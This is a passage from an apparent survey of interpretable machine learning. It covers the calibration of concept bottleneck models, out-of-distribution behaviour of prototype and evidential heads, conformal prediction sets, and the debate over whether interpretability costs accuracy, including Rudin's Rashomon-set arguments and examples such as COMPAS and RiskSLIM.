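LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM get their concept labels or scores from vision-language models, and none of them is well calibrated. LaBo's errors are almost exactly 1 minus the share of positive labels, as they would be if every score were close to 1. Its scores are CLIP's measure of similarity between a picture and a phrase, which is not a probability. LF-CBM's error on skin lesions is lower, at 0.14, but a model that scored every concept near 0 would get 0.12, and LF-CBM's scores there ranked pictures barely better than chance.

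On coloured shapes, the ordinary concept bottleneck identified the concepts almost perfectly, yet its calibration error was 0.38. This is possible because a detector can separate present from absent concepts even when its scores are much too high. For example, a detector that gave every present concept 1 and every absent one 0.44 would make no mistakes with a threshold of 0.5. But 86% of the labels are negative, so its calibration error would be 0.86 × 0.44, or about 0.38.

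The fairest comparison is between VH-CBM and the linear probe, because both used CLIP features and the same number of labelled pictures. The probe did slightly better on coloured shapes but far worse on celebrities and birds. Much of VH-CBM's improvement on celebrities and birds therefore seems to come from the Gaussian process and not just from the human labels. Debole and colleagues measured only the concept scores, so it is unknown whether VH-CBM's class probabilities are equally well calibrated.

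### Inputs unlike the training data

Calibration on test pictures doesn't show how a classifier will behave on pictures of a different kind. A bird classifier given a photograph of a teapot still has to divide a total probability of 1 among its bird classes, and ideally it would do so evenly.

An ordinary linear head can become more confident on an unusual input. If the input makes all the toy network's features ten times as large, the logits become 20, 10 and 0, and the cardinal's probability rises to 0.99995. A head based on distances handles unusual inputs better. Suppose each of three classes has one prototype, with similarity exp(−d²) and a weight of 5.

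| Input | Squared distances | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the first prototype | 0.1, 1.6, 2.3 | 4.52, 1.01, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Far from all three | 5, 6, 7 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

When an input is far from every prototype, all its similarities approach zero. The logits then approach zero too, so the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2019 proof of this by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf. ProtoPNet's similarity also shrinks to zero with distance. If the head adds a different constant to each class's logit, the probabilities instead approach fixed values that depend on those constants and may be unequal.

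Without the softmax, an input far from all components can still get a high output, because classification by components can count a missing part in a class's favour. For the two classes worked out earlier, the outputs for such inputs approach 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. A class that mainly requires parts to be absent could get a high output for an unrelated input, such as a teapot.

A deep backbone removes the guarantee, because the proof concerns distances between features and not between pictures. Nothing in the training prevents the backbone from giving a red teapot nearly the same features as the stored prototype of a cardinal's chest. The classification head would then correctly compute a small distance and a high probability. Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs so that ProtoPNet matched a bird's head to a stomach, which shows how much the two kinds of distance can differ. In practice,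 deep prototype networks often still recognise unfamiliar inputs as unfamiliar. Saralajew and colleagues report that several designs have done so in tests, including PIP-Net, which doesn't use distances. But these results cover only the pictures tested, and the mathematics of the head doesn't guarantee the same for others.

### Counting evidence for each class

A probability of one third for each of three classes can mean that a model knows nothing about an input, or that it has strong evidence for all three. EviNAM, the evidential additive model of Schleibaum and colleagues, tries to separate the two cases. It learns a curve for each feature and class, as other additive models do, but passes each curve's value through a function that makes it positive. The results count as evidence:

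α of class c = 1 + sum of the evidence for c over all features

probability of class c = α of class c / sum of α over all classes

Suppose a table of birds lists only beak length and weight.

| Class | Evidence from beak | Evidence from weight | α | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Tanager | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Finch | close to 0 | close to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The beak contributes 0.4 to the cardinal's probability, the weight 0.2 and the constant 0.1, so the contributions add up to the probability of 0.7 and not just to a logit. The total of the α's measures how much evidence there is. Values of 1, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as 10, 10 and 10, but the first set means that there is no evidence and the second that the evidence conflicts.

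The curves can still mislead a reader, as they can under a softmax, because a class's curve can rise while its probability falls. If a longer beak added 1 to the cardinal's evidence and 3 to the tanager's, the cardinal's curve would rise, but its probability would fall from 7/10 to 8/14, or 0.57. Evidence can't be negative, so a feature can count against a class only by adding evidence for other classes.

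Schleibaum and colleagues compared EviNAM with an ordinary neural additive model and an ensemble of such models on ten classification datasets. EviNAM had the worst average rank for both accuracy and calibration.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EviNAM | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, EviNAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Chess endgame | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
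| Pen-written digits | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Letters | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

They call it competitive, which is fair for the first two datasets, which have only two classes. The large losses came on data with ten or more classes, and the constant of 1 may be part of the reason. With 26 letters, the correct one needs an α of 225 to reach a probability of 0.90, even if there is no evidence for any other. A softmax reaches the same probability when the correct letter's logit is only about 5.4 above the others.

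The evidence for the uncertainty estimates is also thin. Schleibaum and colleagues showed that uncertainty grew outside the range of the training data, but only on artificial problems where the model predicted a number rather than a class. They acknowledge criticism that evidential methods do not measure epistemic uncertainty well, which is the uncertainty that more training data could reduce.

### Sets of classes with a guarantee

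Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of a single answer, built to contain the right class with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Zhang and colleagues combined it with their readable concept classifier of 2025, which compares a picture's concept scores with a list of zeros and ones for each class. For the partly hidden cardinal in the earlier example, the scores were 1.3 away from the cardinal's list, 0.9 from the tanager's and 1.5 from the finch's.

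To choose a threshold, one measures the distance from each of a set of photographs not used in training to the list of its true class. With 99 such photographs, the threshold is the 95th smallest distance. If that is 1.4, the set for the hidden cardinal is "cardinal or tanager", which includes the right answer even though the single closest class was wrong. A reader can also see why each class is included or excluded. For example, 0.8 of the cardinal's distance of 1.3 comes from the crest that the model failed to detect.

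The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its distance to its true class is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the others. This requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new photograph with any of the 99 would not change the odds. The guarantee holds however opaque the backbone is. But the 95% is an average over all photographs, so the rate could be higher for common species and much lower for rare ones.

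Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier and logistic regression at the 95% level on birds, skin lesions and everyday objects. They report how often the sets contained the true class, and how often a set was empty because no class was close enough. For birds, the reported accuracy is 95%, although more than half the sets were empty. An empty set cannot contain the true class, so this figure must exclude empty sets. The last column includes them.

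| Data | Classifier | Reported set accuracy | Empty sets | Pictures whose set contains the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Concept lists | 95.0% | 53.3% | 44% |
| Birds | Logistic regression | 92.1% | 29.5% | 65% |
| Skin lesions | Concept lists | 94.4% | 0% | 94% |
| Skin lesions | Logistic regression | 87.3% | 0% | 87% |
| Objects | Concept lists | 99.9% | 5.4% | 95% |
| Objects | Logistic regression | 100.0% | 5.1% | 95% |

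On objects, both classifiers reach the promised 95% coverage. On skin lesions, the concept lists nearly do, but their sets contain 3.4 of the five possible diagnoses on average, so a doctor would still have to choose among most of them. On birds, the guarantee fails badly for both classifiers, so exchangeability must have been violated. Zhang and colleagues mention that accuracy was much lower on the bird test pictures than on the training pictures. If the pictures used to set the threshold had also been used to train the concept detectors, their distances would have been too small, and the threshold too strict for new pictures.

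Zhang and colleagues present empty sets as a useful way to reject outliers. An empty set would be the best answer for a teapot, but the 95% guarantee doesn't cover teapots because they are not exchangeable with birds. If the backbone placed a teapot close to a cardinal's list, the set would contain "cardinal".

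## Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

Many researchers believe that an interpretable model must be less accurate than an opaque one. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plot families of models along a downward-sloping line, from rule sets and linear models (readable but less accurate) to deep neural networks (accurate but opaque). They add that simple models can compete on simpler problems. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, list the trade-off among the challenges that earlier surveys agree on.

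Rudin objects to a well-known chart, published by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2016, that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises. Its axes have no units, and it isn't based on data. In measured results, the loss of accuracy varies by dataset. For example, using an additive model instead of boosted trees lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 40 percentage points.

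### The argument for a cost

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Interpretability rules out some of the functions a model could otherwise compute. An additive model, for instance, cannot represent "yes only when these two features are equal".
2. On the population that the data come from, the best function in a restricted set can be no more accurate than the best function in a larger set that contains it.
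3. Therefore, interpretability lowers accuracy.

The second premise is certain, because the larger set includes every function in the smaller one. But the conclusion does not follow, since the two best functions may be equally accurate. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite and Ben-David, 2020) analyses interpretability as a restriction of this kind, without defining what makes a function interpretable. It explains why the restriction reduces accuracy in some cases and not in others. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that there is a trade-off only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The accuracy lost in that case is the "price" of interpretability.

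A network that can learn only short rules loses no accuracy on a task that short rules fully describe. In tic-tac-toe, for example, each of the eight winning lines can be written as a short rule.

Restricting a network to readable functions can even improve accuracy when data are limited, because a larger set of functions contains more that fit a small sample by luck. Suppose the best black-box function is wrong 8% of the time and the best readable one 10%. With a few hundred examples, training might produce a black box 5 percentage points worse than the best black box, and a readable model only 1 point worse than the best readable one. The readable model would then have the lower error, 11% against 13%. With a million examples, both shortfalls would almost disappear, and the black box would be about 2 points more accurate. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect on knee X-rays, where a concept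 bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match an ordinary network.

The restriction may also apply only to the last layer. Wan and colleagues observe that research on interpretable image recognition mostly concerns the classification head and the features it receives, while work on the backbone is at an early stage. An unrestricted backbone can learn features that suit a restricted head, so the whole network may still compute almost any function. This protects accuracy but leaves most of the calculation unreadable. A small loss of accuracy in such a network is therefore little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by making the whole network readable.

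### Rudin's case against a necessary cost

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, though she does not claim that they never do. Her evidence comes mainly from tables whose columns have a clear meaning. She finds that on such data, logistic regression or a short list of rules is often about as accurate as boosted trees or a neural network.

One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But because the team could read its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*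 (Rudin, 2025) adds that the power engineers' comments on the models helped to find the problems. Rudin concludes that interpretability can raise accuracy over a whole project, which a contest on a fixed dataset cannot show. However, the project had no comparison team, and one using a black box with post-hoc explanations might have found some of the same mistakes.

Another example is the COMPAS score for predicting rearrest, which draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. An algorithm called CORELS found them by searching for the list of rules with the best balance of accuracy and length.

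Experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of training a powerful model, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model was no more accurate than a public one, but it leaves open whether complexity makes learned models more accurate. To argue that it doesn't, Rudin cites other studies, in which interpretable and standard learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

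For images, her main evidence is ProtoPNet, which she helped develop. She says such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. In the published results, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below that of the black boxes to 2.9 points above.

### Why many good models might include a simple one

Rudin also has a theoretical argument that accurate models can be simple. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin thinks the Rashomon effect undermines that belief, because if there are many good models, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

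Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose loss on the training data is close to that of the best model:

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the best model is wrong 20% of the time, and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the class of models under consideration.

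In their easiest case, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple models as a random sample of a larger class. Suppose the class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. The chance that 526 randomly chosen models are all bad is 0.99 to the power of 526, or about 0.5%, so a set of 526 simple models almost certainly contains a good one. If only 0.1% of the class is good, the same certainty requires 5,156 simple models. They acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models at random.

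Their more general theorem needs two conditions:

- *The loss is smooth.* If two models' predictions differ by at most δ, their losses differ by at most K × δ, for some constant K.
- *Simple models can imitate good complex ones.* Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it.

Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models. If one can pick k good models that are all more than 2δ apart from each other, the set contains at least k simple models.

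The result depends mainly on the second condition. If even one good complex model has a simple model within δ, smoothness alone ensures that the simple model's loss is at most K × δ higher. A large Rashomon set gives more simple models to choose from, but it doesn't explain why simple models should be close to complex ones. For deep image networks, the two sides disagree about whether they are. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

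One of the mathematical results they cite suggests why tables and photographs might differ. It concerns approximating a smooth function of d inputs by dividing the input space into N regions and giving each a constant output, much like the leaves of a decision tree. The error is at most

C × N^(−1/d)

where C depends on the function. To halve this limit, one needs 2^d times as many regions. That is 8 times as many for three inputs and 1,024 times as many for ten. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the factor is a number with 925 digits. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, so a much simpler approximation may exist, but this result gives no reason to expect one.

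When several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, so a search for a simple model may well succeed. This is useful to know in advance because finding the best short rule list or scoring sheet can take a lot of computation.

### Noisy labels and clean ones

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. Their answer is noise in the labels, meaning that the features do not fully determine the outcome. Whether a person commits another crime within two years, for example, may depend on whether they find a job. The argument has four steps:

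1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case.
2. With more variation, a model that fits the training data well is more likely to do badly on new data.
3. An analyst notices this when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best one.

Randomly flipping yes-or-no labels can increase the variance of a model's loss. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and noise then flips 20% of the labels. The model now appears wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

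Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. A better model, with an error of 5%, would appear wrong on 23% of cases in the noisy test, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 5 points to 3. If the flips represent real chance events, the better model can gain only 3 points. If they are clerical errors, it is still 5 points ahead on the correct labels, and the noisy test understates its advantage.

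Semenova and colleagues calculated Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, using decision trees of different depths and linear models with one to four features. The ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also added noise to 12 datasets and found that, on average, more trees performed nearly as well as the best one. They concede that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

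The ratio for a simple class counts models that are close to the best *simple* model, so a large ratio does not show that the class is good enough. The third step requires evidence that simple models do as well as complex ones on held-out data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) treats the simple models as representatives of the complex class, but this again assumes that simple models can imitate complex ones.

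These experiments also measure only whether answers are right or wrong. A model gets the same credit for giving the correct class a probability of 0.51 as for giving it 0.99. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for someone who relies on the probabilities, because two models in the same Rashomon set can differ greatly in the quality of their class probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues' additive model and boosted trees did on the Sensorless data.

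Rudin accepts that the Rashomon argument may apply less to problems without noise. She counts computer vision among these, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and says that very complex networks now dominate both vision and language. The line between noisy and noise-free problems is not sharp, since a leaf may hide the part of a bird that would identify it. Still, the argument gives little reason to expect interpretability without losing accuracy on photographs or text.

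She also writes that such networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. This looks too confident given that, by late 2026, the pretrained network Kumo-Tabular was far ahead of the explainable boosting machine on the TabArena leaderboard. TabArena does not separate noisy datasets from clean ones, so these results don't refute her theory, but they show that complex models can have a clear advantage on tabular data.

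### What makes a comparison fair

The difference in accuracy between two models shows the effect of interpretability only if the models are otherwise the same. Both should have the same backbone and pretraining, use images of the same size and cropping, and receive the same amount of training and tuning. Researchers should also state how they measured interpretability, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether a model gained accuracy by giving worse explanations.

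These details can affect accuracy more than the interpretable design does. For example, cropping the photographs to the bird changed ProtoPNet's accuracy more than the prototypes did.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. When Arya and colleagues converted a ResNet-50 with newer pretrained weights into a B-cos network, it reached 77.3% on ImageNet. Their results allow three comparisons:

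| Compared with | Accuracy | Lead of the converted network |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch | 75.9% | +1.4 points |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with older weights | 76.1% | +1.2 points |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 with newer weights | 80.9% | −3.6 points |

The first row shows progress among B-cos networks. The second mixes the effect of the interpretable design with that of better pretraining, so the gain in accuracy may not come from interpretability. Only the third compares the converted network with the original, and it shows that conversion lowers accuracy despite the extra training.

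Whether interpretability reduces accuracy also depends on which models count as interpretable. On the Sensorless data, interpretable models score 16.7 points below boosted trees if only linear models count, but 0.2 points below if additive models count too. Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a trade-off because the interpretable models he had in mind were linear models and trees built by CART, his own method from 1984.

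CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall, so a poor CART tree doesn't prove that no good small tree exists. According to Rudin, newer algorithms can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. She has long complained about comparisons between CART and the latest neural networks. Comparisons can also be unfair in the other direction, because a carefully optimised readable model can look good next to an untuned black box.

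### Several designs under one protocol

*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) comes close to a fair test on the CUB bird photographs. It compares several concept models that all use the same kind of backbone, a vision transformer called DINOv2. One of them builds its concepts from the paper's own prototypes. Simple concept bottleneck models were the most accurate, but they scored poorly on a measure of whether their concepts can be trusted.

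*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on tabular data by Johansson and colleagues, covering 16 classification tasks from drug research. They tested ensembles, which combine many models, against decision trees and rule lists. Random forests did best, beating the leading transparent method, Chipper, by an average of less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in the area under the ROC curve. The paper calls this a limited penalty, but guessing already gives an area of 0.5, so a loss close to 0.1 would be nearly a fifth of the range between guessing and a perfect score. The comparison also left out additive models, which are transparent and might have narrowed the gap.

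The rankings of additive models vary across the larger classification benchmarks. One model ranked in the top quarter in the tests by Dimitriadis and colleagues, while another ranked only around the middle on TabArena. The two benchmarks also included different competitors, and the higher-ranking model has far more plots to read.

The comparisons of image networks seem to cover only one or two families at a time. Published figures for prototype networks, classification by components, B-cos networks and concept models come from different backbones and training procedures, so they cannot show which design loses the least accuracy.

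### Readable models in use

Doctors have built by hand hundreds of scoring systems in which a patient gets a few points for each risk factor and the total indicates the risk. Rudin describes an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that learns such systems from data. One system it learned uses five items to predict whether a person released from prison will be arrested within three years. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, as does release between the ages of 18 and 24, while release at 40 or older subtracts one.

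| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Each percentage is found by subtracting 1 from the score and applying the sigmoid. If only the first two items apply to someone, their score is 2, so the logit is 1 and the risk is 73.1%. A judge can check this probability with pencil and paper.

People also make fewer mistakes on simple forms. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. Users can also see what a readable form leaves out. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know they have to allow for this themselves.

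The best-known case in credit is a competition that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. Her result is good evidence about accuracy on one realistic dataset, but it does not show how lenders would use such a model or whether they would make better loans.

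An opaque network that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin claims that an interpretable model would have exposed this. This claim is too strong for image networks in general, since the prototype explanations that Hoffmann and colleagues tested did not reveal that the network relied on traces of JPEG compression.

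Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also offers a weaker alternative, which would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both rules would depend on fair comparisons, since a seller could make the interpretable model look bad by tuning it poorly.

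European law does not go this far. In *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models*, Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023) discuss the "right to explanation" that some lawyers find in the EU's data protection regulation and others dispute. They think a separate explanation of how much each input mattered may serve courts better, which is the post-hoc approach that Rudin opposes.

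None of these cases measured whether readable predictions improved people's decisions. Developers benefited most clearly, as in the New York project. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a study of public-policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also did not find interpretable models inherently easier to explain than black boxes. The HIVE study of image networks found that explanations made people trust wrong predictions as well as right ones.
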